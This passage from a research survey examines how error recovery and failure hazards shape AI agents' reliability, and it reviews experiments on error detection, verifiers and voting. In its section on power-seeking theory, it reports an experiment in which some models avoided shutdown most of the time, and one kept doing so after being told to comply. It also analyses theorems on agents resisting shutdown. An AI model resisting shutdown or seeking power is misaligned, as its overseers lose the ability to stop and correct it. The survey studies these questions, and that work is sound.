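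| Remove the hazard from a run that already earns 1 unit per step | 152 | 35 | 0 |

Each column adds up to 200, so in this example a lower hazard raises the value of the tool by exactly as much as it reduces the value of protection. But accumulation can restore the motive for protection. If the agent's income rises to five units per step, removing a 0.2% hazard is worth 177 units, more than the 152 units that removing a 2% hazard is worth when the agent earns one unit per step.

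The two effects are opposite only if recovery reduces the same hazard that self-protection would remove. Error recovery doesn't reduce the chance that people will shut the agent down. Suppose that chance is 0.2% at each step, on top of the hazard from the agent's own errors. With an error hazard of 2%, avoiding shutdown is worth only about 4 units over 200 steps, since the agent will probably fail soon anyway. With an error hazard of 0.2%, it is worth 27 units, so better error recovery makes avoiding shutdown almost seven times as valuable.

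How much a setback harms an agent also depends on whether the agent can reverse it. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve a range of goals from there, with future rewards discounted by a factor γ per step and the result scaled to a reward per step. They prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, its power in the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.02 at γ = 0.98 and 0.002 at γ = 0.998. An agent that can quickly undo a setback therefore has little reason to give up reward to prevent it.

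Shutdown in their model is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, whereas people may resume a paused session from a checkpoint. If the agent expects them to resume it with nothing lost, avoiding the pause saves the agent only the time it would have spent paused.

### How discounting enters theories of power-seeking

Research on instrumental convergence is about whether agents with many different goals would find it worthwhile to stay in operation and gain power, which is a broader version of the investment question. As before, a constant hazard can take the place of the discount factor γ, and a low hazard corresponds to γ close to 1.

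Some of the formal results hold even for an agent that discounts the future heavily. In the main example of Turner and colleagues, an agent at a fork can go left to a small group of states or right to a larger one. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. At γ = 0, both directions are equally likely to be best, because the agent compares only the next state on each side. At every γ strictly between 0 and 1, going right is more likely to be best. An agent with a high failure hazard could therefore still have reason to keep its options open.

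The discount factor also affects which states give the agent more power. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, shows that at γ = 0, in a simple environment without chance events, the agent has the most power in the state with the most possible next states. When γ is close to 1, the states where the agent can eventually settle matter more. In one example, an action leads to more power than its alternative at low γ but less at high γ. A lower hazard may therefore make a different kind of early action worthwhile, such as building a tool for the whole project instead of gathering data for the next few steps.

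A hazard of zero can remove the reason to act early. Turner proves that at γ = 1, if an agent can stay where it is, no other action gives it more power. It can already reach everything it might later need, and delay doesn't reduce the value of getting there. Real tasks end, so there is still some reason to act early. In the shop example with no hazard, buying the software ten steps late loses ten steps of benefit.

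Gaining power can also be a waste of time. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a position with a power of 0.75 and another to a position with a power of 0.67. If each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the higher-power action is best for only a third of reward functions. Early investment can be wasted in the same way, since an agent with a single narrow task may have no use for a general-purpose tool.

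*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) derives a threshold for the discount factor. In its model, an agent that has learned a goal consistent with its training faces a new situation, where it can either shut down and collect that state's reward once or continue to states it can visit repeatedly. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to one of these repeatable states. If V is greater than 1 and a goal favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the repeatable state gives a goal that favours continuing. Both goals fit the training equally well because the agent saw neither state during training. With n such repeatable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, so nine states are enough for 90%.

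If an agent can reach a state in k steps and then stay there, V equals γ^(k − 1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.98, V is above 1 for states up to 194 steps away, and at γ = 0.998 the limit is about 3,100 steps. A tenfold cut in the hazard can therefore extend the theorem to many more distant states, but for a state one step away, V is above 1 at any γ above zero. In environments with many nearby options, a high hazard would not be enough to make shutdown preferable under most of these goals.

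Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, derives a limited form of instrumental convergence without a discount factor. Tarsney notes that earlier theorems assume agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. The paper instead studies decision trees where an agent may assign any values to the final outcomes. A position gives the agent more power if it lets the agent choose from a wider set of probability distributions over outcomes. If having more money expands this set in every direction, an agent that cares at all which outcome occurs will prefer to have more money and will accept some risk to get it.

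Failure is part of that risk in Tarsney's framework. Ten extra steps carry an 18% chance of failure if the hazard is 2% per step, and a 2% chance if it is 0.2%. If a failed run is worth nothing, the more powerful position has to be worth 22% more than the alternative at the higher hazard and 2% more at the lower one. These are the same thresholds as for the forecast.

However, in many choices, no option gives the agent more power in every respect. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One tool lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 50%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first tool, because it guarantees an outcome the agent likes, while the second leaves a one-in-six risk of the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second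 tool, which gives it a 50% chance of that outcome instead of 33%. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict such choices without information about the agent's goals, which lowering the hazard does not provide.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Even then, seeking power may not be worthwhile, because the downsides may be too great or the agent's prospects may already be good without it. Recovery makes long plans more likely to succeed, but it also improves the agent's prospects without seeking power. If recovery raises an agent's task completion rate from 13% to 82%, the most that extra power could add falls from 87 percentage points to 18.

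### What an agent needs besides a low hazard

In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out conditions for an AI system to seek power in ways its developers did not intend. The agent has to make and carry out plans, and it has to care about consequences far enough ahead to acquire power and then use it. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might be useful in principle, but the agent may not have time to hack into other machines and benefit from them. Error recovery cannot remove this limit, because a deadline cuts off later benefits even when the failure hazard is zero.

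Seeking power also has to be the agent's best option overall. Carlsmith compares the best plan that involves seeking power with the best plan that does not, including each plan's chance of success, how much the agent values the power, how much it dislikes the steps required, and how bad failure would be. Better recovery may raise the chance of success, but it would not make an agent care about results five years away. People would also still remember a failed attempt to steal from them after a rollback.

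Thorstad argues that the power-seeking theorems do not support the strong claim behind fears of catastrophe, that many kinds of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A result about avoiding shutdown directly concerns how an agent would respond to people who try to stop it, not whether it would set out to disempower them. Turner and colleagues connect the two through their conjecture about accumulating resources, but Thorstad points out that they give no extended argument for it.

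Thorstad also questions what follows from counting options. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions would now favour entering the network, so developers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent might treat all these states as much the same, in which case we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

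A related objection concerns swapping rewards between states. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have turned out that way. The objection also applies to Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that training selects a goal at random from all those that fit. Their other simplifying assumptions include a high discount factor and a new situation from which the agent cannot return to familiar states.

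Thorstad's objections do not depend on the discount factor, so they still apply when the hazard is lower. They are weaker against ordinary investments, such as writing a script for an assigned task. The user has already supplied the goal in these cases, so the argument for investing does not rely on a claim about most possible goals.

Even an agent with an assigned task may have conflicting aims. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that self-preservation can help with one goal and still be a poor choice for an agent that also values human preferences. To predict an agent's behaviour, we would need to know all its goals and how it weighs them. An agent told to limit spending might likewise turn down a tool that would pay for itself.

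The agent also has to respond to the value of surviving. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. The instruction did not change how many problems remained, so the value of surviving to solve them cannot by itself explain the drops. The models may have been responding mainly to how they interpreted their instructions.

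A model could respond to a lower hazard by reasoning about it. It would need to know that the scaffold saves its work, estimate how long the run will probably last, and use that estimate to decide what to do first. Carlsmith notes that a language model may be able to plan without its plans driving its behaviour. It may also abandon a plan halfway. If the shop's agent has only a 50% chance of using its new software at all, the break-even return at a hazard of 0.2% doubles to 1.2%.

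Training could produce the same response without explicit reasoning. If developers train a model with checkpoints in place, more runs will last long enough to benefit from early investments, and reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency to make them. A model trained on runs that often fail may instead learn to take quick gains, and may keep doing so after engineers add checkpoints, especially if nothing in its context mentions them.

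## Experiments on whether models notice and repair their own errors

In the mathematical models, the chances of noticing and repairing an error were numbers we could choose. To measure these chances in AI models, researchers put a model in a situation that already contains an error and record what it does next.

### How past errors affect later steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

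Each turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so earlier mistakes didn't count against later turns. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Most models did somewhat worse than at the start even with an error-free history, which the length of the conversation can explain, but they did worse still when the history contained errors. This is the *self-conditioning effect*, in which a model becomes more likely to make new errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. The proposed explanation is that models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a series of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another wrong sum.

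Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, showed the effect. They were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

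Self-conditioning breaks the assumption of independent steps behind the formula p^N, because the chance of an error now depends on what is in the history. This matters most for agents that can recover. If every error is fatal, the run ends at the first one, so only the error rate with a clean history matters. An agent that recovers continues with the error in its history unless the scaffold deletes it. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps with a clean history and on 5% once the history contains an error. Over a 100-step run, it makes one error on average if the scaffold repairs each error and deletes it from the history, and about 2.5 if the scaffold repairs the errors but leaves them there.

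Prompting models to verify the previous total before each turn had mixed results. Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. That is easy in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs, which is true of few real tasks.

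### Errors in the history and errors in the world

In the running-sum task, the error exists only in the conversation, but an agent's error may also be in a file or database, where it stays after someone edits the history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They edited the history and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then measured what share of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, held the right value at the end.

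With the original history, the models scored 50%. They scored 44% when the history was edited to show the agent entering the right value, although the grid still held the wrong one. A note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an equally long note with no useful content. Accuracy was not the only difference between the corrective note and the edited history, since the note also came from the user and made clear that work remained.

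In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues kept or undid an agent's change to a database and separately showed a message reporting success or failure. Compared with the failure message, the success message lowered the task completion rate from 45% to 28% when the change had been undone, but raised it from 38% to 49% when the change had been kept. Deleting errors from the history therefore helps only if the scaffold also repairs the environment, since deletion can otherwise hide an error that still needs fixing.

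### Agents that resume their own failed runs

The most direct test of recovery on long tasks is *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied six agents that operate a desktop computer. The researchers built long tasks by joining shorter ones, so that a value found in one application became an input to the next. For each of 619 failed runs, they located the *root cause*, the earliest uncorrected mistake that made the run fail, and removed any unrelated mistakes before it. They then restored the computer to its state 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause and let the same agent continue for up to 100 steps, without telling it that anything was wrong.

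The table shows the range of results across the six starting points. An agent counted as recognising the error if it expressed doubt about the earlier work in its first three passages of reasoning. It counted as completing a task if at least one of three attempts met every requirement.

| Agent | Completed shorter tasks from a clean start | Recognised the inherited error | Completed the task after taking over |
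|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the shorter tasks from a clean start but recognised at most 18.5% of its own inherited errors. OpenCUA-72B, which completed 5.1% of the shorter tasks, recognised up to 26.1%. Skill at a task therefore appears to be a poor guide to how well an agent notices its own mistakes. However, the clean-start tasks were easier, and each agent was tested only on its own failures. A strong agent avoids obvious mistakes, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

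Averaged over the six agents, individual runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent recognised the error and 12.2% when it did not. Even if recognition caused the whole difference, making every agent recognise every error would raise the average only to 15.6%. Hu and colleagues found that agents often identified a problem and then left the affected data unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences. The benefit of recognition may be larger than the 3.4-point gap, because an agent that noticed the error after its third passage of reasoning counted as unaware.

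The gap between these success rates is more reliable than the rates themselves. One agent succeeded in more than 31% of individual runs in both groups, yet no agent completed more than 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three runs. The two figures cannot both be right if they cover the same runs and use the stated definitions.

Agents could see only the last 20 screenshots, so those starting at step 25 could no longer see the root cause of the error. When GPT 5.5 started at step 25 instead of step 20, its recognition rate rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, but its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. This may be because an error's symptoms become easier to see as it spreads, while its origin becomes harder to trace. However, the later starting points include only errors that stayed hidden for longer, so the step 20 and step 25 results come from different sets of tasks.

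Training improved recognition of errors more than recovery from them. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples of agents recovering from errors. Its average recognition rate rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, but its completion rate after taking over rose from 0.2% to 1.9%. Training on a similar amount of error-free successful work raised recognition to 23.6%. The recovery examples also raised the model's score on the shorter tasks from 9.2% to 24.5%, so a better score from a clean start may partly reflect better recovery.

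### Telling the agent about its error

If agents fail to recover mainly because they don't notice errors, pointing out the error should help. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested this with 129 saved states from real agent runs, each containing one unrepaired error. Twelve models continued from these states with four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan that described the damage and, where possible, a tested way to undo it.

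| Help given | Errors corrected, all models | Errors corrected, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 21% |
| Notice of an error | 2% | 21% |
| Location of the error | 2% | 27% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 43% |

For most models, neither the notice nor the location made a difference. The errors that had no possible fix do not explain this result. On one benchmark, Dokme and colleagues looked only at errors they had already shown could be fixed. A notice or a location still changed almost nothing, while a plan raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 out of 228 runs. The plan's benefit did not come only from help with the repair, because the plan also explained what was wrong, and an agent may know which action was a mistake without understanding what that action changed.

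In customer-service tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of runs without a plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. It also made more use of each level of help in these tasks. Its correction rate there rose from 24% with no help to 29%, 37% and 42% at successive levels. A verifier that only flags errors could be useful for a model like this, but a weaker model may need one that also explains them.

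Correcting the error was often not enough to finish the task. Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 38 errors in the customer-service tasks when it had a plan, but never went on to achieve the user's goal. On another benchmark, models with a plan corrected the error in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them. A high task success rate can also hide missing repairs. In a set of tasks involving personal apps, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, and some of these errors were duplicate payments.

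*ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark of errors in tool calls, also suggests that models find it harder to repair errors than to find them. Models were fairly good at locating the errors but scored lowest on revising their plans. The revised plans were often inefficient, but at least 89% of them could still complete the task in later rounds.

### Explicit errors and silent ones

Agents notice errors more often when something signals them. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into the tools that six models used on 24 tasks. Some faults produced an error message, while others returned a plausible but wrong value. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of cases with an error message and 58.8% of cases with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs without an inserted fault, so wrong values raised the reporting rate about half as much as error messages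 did. Telling agents to check every result did not improve detection.

Noticing a fault did not guarantee recovery. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it reached the same final state as the model's run without a fault. The baseline is 63.3%, the rate at which two runs without faults matched. Only a message that a tool was unavailable clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. The tool worked again at the next call, so the agents could have recovered by retrying. The wrong values had no clear effect on the final state, perhaps because they changed what the agent saw but not the underlying data.

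A more open-ended experiment shows a similar contrast between errors with and without a signal. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 14 agents in a shared survival game for seven hours. Every agent whose character ran out of food eventually found some. Every builder that chose an invalid site eventually found a valid one, although one agent made 468 failed attempts first. All but one of the agents that lacked materials or lost a fight later crafted an item or won a fight.

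The agents were much worse at noticing what they had left out. Five of them built all 37 parts of a house, but only three added a door lock, which required two pieces of wood and one stone. The game's guide described the lock on the same page as the house. The other two agents moved on when the construction counter reached 37 out of 37. Twelve of the 14 agents also filled at most two of their character's five equipment slots, and many entered dungeons without full armour.

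These results contrast different kinds of problem rather than recovery rates for the same problem. The game keeps signalling that a character is starving until it eats, but nothing in it stops an agent that forgets a lock. Some omissions may also have been reasonable choices about how to spend limited time. Lin and colleagues ran the experiment once and counted any eventual recovery as a success, however many attempts it took, though an agent with a tighter budget might not have lasted through 468 failures.

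### Measuring recovery step by step

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, tried to find a general formula for recovery from failed tool calls. Their measure is *expected recovery regret*, or ERR. They give each step a loss of 1 if it ends in an unresolved failure, plus a smaller amount for the text it uses, and discount later losses by a factor γ of 0.9 per step. ERR is the expected total loss of an agent's recovery method minus that of the best possible method. Their proposed law estimates it from an efficiency score:

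ERR ≈ (1 − ES)/(1 − γ), where ES = RR/(1 + 0.5C)

Here RR is the share of runs that succeed and C is their cost on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, the predicted regret is ten times the amount by which efficiency falls short of 1. A model with no recovery method had an efficiency of 0.312, so its predicted regret was 6.88, compared with a reported value of 7.17. For FORTIFY, the best method, the predicted regret was 1.86 and the reported value was 1.87.

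The close match is weaker evidence than it looks. Both sides of the equation include failures and costs from the same runs, so they should correlate even without a deeper law. The derivation also contains an unknown constant that Vuddanti and Chittiprolu absorb into the scale instead of measuring. They tested two other ways of combining success and cost, which ranked the methods identically but missed the reported values by 15% and 19% on average. Because the rankings were identical, the case for the law depends on the exact size of the regret.

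That size is in doubt. The best possible method is unknown, so the paper uses the best method tested as its reference, and that method should therefore have a regret of zero, not 1.87. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that the shared reference could account for part of the match and that they have not tried another. Until someone uses the formula to predict the results of new methods against an independent reference, it is better treated as a summary of these experiments than as a law.

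The results for individual steps use a recovery score, which is the success rate minus a penalty for repeated tool calls. Without a recovery method, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 34.8% at the first step, 3.9% at the fourth and 0% at the sixth. FORTIFY, which trains on artificial failures and retrieves examples of similar repairs, fell from 78.3% to 59.5%. In the three-state model from the mathematical section, the chance of recovery stays the same for as long as an error remains. These results suggest that this chance can fall quickly, in which case early recovery is worth more than the model implies.

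### What reasoning models changed

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse. *The Horizon Gap* describes a later proposal, the *Error Depth Hypothesis*, for why this might persist as models improve. According to this hypothesis, stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones lie deeper in their understanding of the problem, so a second look is less likely to catch them.

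Models that reason before answering have since weakened part of the old finding. Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task and let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at more than six additions, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These are mainly gains in base reliability, since the models were avoiding errors rather than repairing ones already in their work.

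The evidence on noticing errors is less favourable. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with models from the same families that answer more directly. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their plans 10.4 points more often, with no difference in recovery. These reasoning models had a small reasoning budget and were far from the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6.1-sol's results suggest that newer models can handle errors much better, but it still fully recovered without help in only 16% of cases.

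### Detection or repair

Failing to notice an error is the main obstacle to recovery when the error gives no signal and is simple to fix. The survival game shows this most clearly, because the agents that forgot the lock had already done far harder building work. In Kraishan's experiment, detection was weaker than repair for wrong values, but the reverse was true when a tool seemed to be missing.

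Repair limits recovery more than detection does when an error has already changed files, accounts or later work. Most models in *SecondChance* could not fix such errors even when they had the errors' locations. The computer-use agents were weak at both detection and repair, but most of their runs failed even after they detected the error. The running-sum and ERR experiments do not measure detection and repair separately, although the failed self-checks show that checking for errors can introduce new ones.

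For errors of this second kind, an outside verifier that only flags them would lower the effective hazard much less than we would expect from its accuracy, unless the scaffold also explains the error, restores an earlier state or starts a new attempt.

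## Experiments on verifiers, repeated attempts and scaffolds with the model held fixed

When a model cannot fix its own error, the software around it can run the task again and keep the better result. The clearest way to measure how much reliability this adds is to keep the model fixed and vary only the number of attempts, the checks or the scaffold.

### Choosing among finished runs

The simplest approach is to let an agent attempt a task several times from a clean start and submit one of the results. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tests this with Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters that is much smaller than the agents it judges. Scout was trained on 1,904 agent runs, with each step labeled right or wrong. It estimates the probability that each attempt is correct, and the software submits the attempt with the highest probability.

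| Benchmark | Runs per task | Success of a single run | Success of the run Scout chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 command-line tasks) | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues) | 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (analysis of biological data) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The Terminal-Bench result is the best test of selection alone, because Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all five runs of each task from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in one scaffold. Choosing among those runs with Scout cut the failure rate from 18.2% to 9.8%. The SWE-bench runs came from three different models, one run each, so the gain there includes the benefit of switching between models. Scout had trained mostly on terminal tasks and never on scientific ones, and on BixBench the gain was only three points with sixteen runs per task.

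Larger models without this training were worse at choosing among runs. On the Terminal-Bench runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 80.9%. Flash's score was slightly below the rate for a run picked at random, so its choices among five runs gave no gain over a single run.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Kwok, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task and used a verifier to choose one. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and the verifier's choice succeeded 86.5% of the time. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have raised the rate to 92.1%. The verifier therefore captured a little over a third of the possible gain, and a better one could capture more.

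That verifier was an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read two runs side by side and scored each on a 20-level scale. Because single scores often tie, the software averaged all the levels, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. In one task, two runs had sped up a database query, but only one had compared its output with the original query's. When the model gave each run a single score from 1 to 5, they tied in 88 of 100 comparisons. The weighted average on the 20-level scale favoured the right run in 77 of 100.

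Repeating the comparison helped less than independent checks would. Across a larger set of runs, sixteen repetitions raised the verifier's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Kwok and colleagues attribute the levelling off in accuracy to biases that recur on harder examples, which is the shared blind spot described in the mathematical section.

Selection among runs and repair within a run can produce the same success rate, but only repair lowers the hazard per step. In the earlier 100-step task, 13% of runs succeed at a hazard of 2% per step. Five independent runs and a perfect verifier would raise the success rate to 51%. Repair within a single run could reach the same rate by cutting the hazard to about 0.7% per step.

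With repair, the ten steps of early data collection in the market forecast example are worthwhile if the data raises the payoff by at least 7%. With selection, the data has to raise it by 17%, because each of the five runs is as fragile as before and the extra steps lengthen all of them. The threshold for a single run with neither method was 22%. Selection therefore weakens the implicit discount on early work much less than repair does, even when the two methods get the same benchmark score.

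Selection also requires a separate copy of the environment for each run. If five runs each place an order with a real supplier, the company gets five orders, whichever run the verifier picks. *Locating Hidden Failures* proposes using a verifier to flag mistakes during a run, but its selection experiments compared only finished runs. The results of *SecondChance* suggest that a flag alone would not be enough for most models.

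### Voting on single steps

Software can also choose between candidate answers before each step takes effect, to keep errors out of the run. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Their system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering.

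Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The software kept sampling answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments models read and write), because such answers often came from confused reasoning.

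Let p be the chance that one answer is right, and suppose that all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of completing s steps without an error is the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the power s. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, which is roughly the model's rate on short answers, taking the first answer every time would give practically no chance of finishing a million moves. Accepting an answer only once it leads by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

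The next table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of finishing without an error, and the average number of samples this takes.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Lead, 1,000 steps | Samples per step | Lead, 1 million steps | Samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 2.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 3 | 3.1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 5 | 6.3 | 8 | 10 |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of samples grows in proportion to s ln s. In every row, a task a thousand times as long takes less than twice as many samples per step. Stopping as soon as one answer is far enough ahead also reduces the number of samples, from more than 250 per step to about 95 in the earlier example of a model that is right 60% of the time.

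The low cost depends on asking for few moves per call. At a 1% error rate over a million moves, asking for 100 moves per call would roughly double the cost per move. Asking for 1,000 would multiply the cost by about 17,000, because nearly every answer would contain a mistake and hardly any two would match.

The experiment shows that software can push the effective hazard far below the model's own error rate. It also had unusually good conditions for doing so. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out how to divide the task. The position of the discs contained everything relevant about the past. Each position had one correct next move under that strategy, and the software could count votes by looking for exact matches. Two programmers who write the same billing function correctly will almost never produce identical text, so voting on code needs some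 other way to decide which answers agree. (A short conventional program also solves the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it to study long chains of model calls.)

The moves were also nearly uniform in difficulty. In a preliminary test on 10,000 of them, two sets of answers had no errors on the same move. Over the full task, one move needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer was far enough ahead. When the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding those answers removed some of this overlap. If the wrong answer is more likely than the right one at even a single step, adding votes makes failure more likely.

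Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to break a task into suitable steps automatically, although a version of their method that splits tasks itself gave promising early results on multiplying large numbers. Until that works more widely, the cost formula applies only to procedures that someone has already broken into small, checkable steps.

### Failures that repeat

Ordinary agent tasks are much less uniform than moves in a puzzle, which limits how much retries can help. The best data come from METR, a non-profit research group that runs AI systems several times on software tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed METR's results for 26 systems on 228 tasks. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected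 if a system's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes people and its runs were otherwise independent.

Runs of the same task can agree even if no run affects another. Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, and if it nearly always solves one and nearly always fails the other, its runs on each task will mostly agree. Zhao suggests that runs launched together may also agree because they share an infrastructure fault or produce almost the same output. The cause matters for retries, because waiting an hour may fix a network problem but won't help with a task that is beyond the model.

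In other experiments too, repeated attempts at the same task tended to have the same outcome. If GPT-5.5's five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task had been independent, with the same 83.1% chance of success on every task, at least one would have succeeded on 99.99% of tasks. The actual figure was 92.1%, so all five attempts failed on about seven of the 89 tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reran unchanged coding agents on 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, and typically 13% of outcomes differed between two runs. At the measured success rates, about 30% to 50% would have differed if the runs had been independent and the tasks equally hard.

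The table shows how this affects retries for a hypothetical agent attempting 100 tasks. The agent always solves 39 of them, never solves another 39, and has an even chance at each attempt on the remaining 22. With three runs per task, all three would have the same outcome on about 83% of tasks, as in METR's data. The second column gives the number of tasks solved if a perfect verifier checks each attempt. The last two columns assume that the verifier accepts every right answer and a fifth of wrong ones, and that the agent stops at the first accepted answer.

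| Attempts allowed | Solved, perfect verifier | Solved, imperfect verifier | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 58 | 56 | 22 |
| 10 | 61 | 57 | 38 |

Three attempts solve 58% of these tasks, whereas three independent attempts would solve 87.5%, and no number of attempts can solve more than 61%. With the imperfect verifier, going from three attempts to ten adds one correct answer and sixteen wrong ones. Most of the wrong answers come from the 39 impossible tasks, where another attempt can only produce another wrong answer that the verifier might accept. The last column would stay near 10 if the agent repeated the same wrong answer and the verifier repeated its verdict, but then retrying those tasks would have no benefit.

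Some strong models are worse verifiers than the one in this example. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, six strong models judged SWE-bench runs by reading the record. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 68% of the failed runs. GPT-5.5 missed 18%, but its reported precision implies that it also rejected about 55% of the successful ones. If half of an agent's attempts are right and these rates hold for every attempt, the formula for imperfect verification implies that 45% of the results Opus 4.6 accepts would be wrong. With GPT-5.5, 28% would be wrong, and each accepted result would take about three attempts.

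More varied attempts would raise the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves. Kwok and colleagues found that 88 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks had at least one successful run on the public leaderboard, but those runs came from many models. In Liu and Han's experiment, moving the same model to a different scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as rerunning it in the original scaffold. For coding, at least, a new scaffold seems to add little more variety than another attempt in the old one.

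### Scaffolds that make little difference

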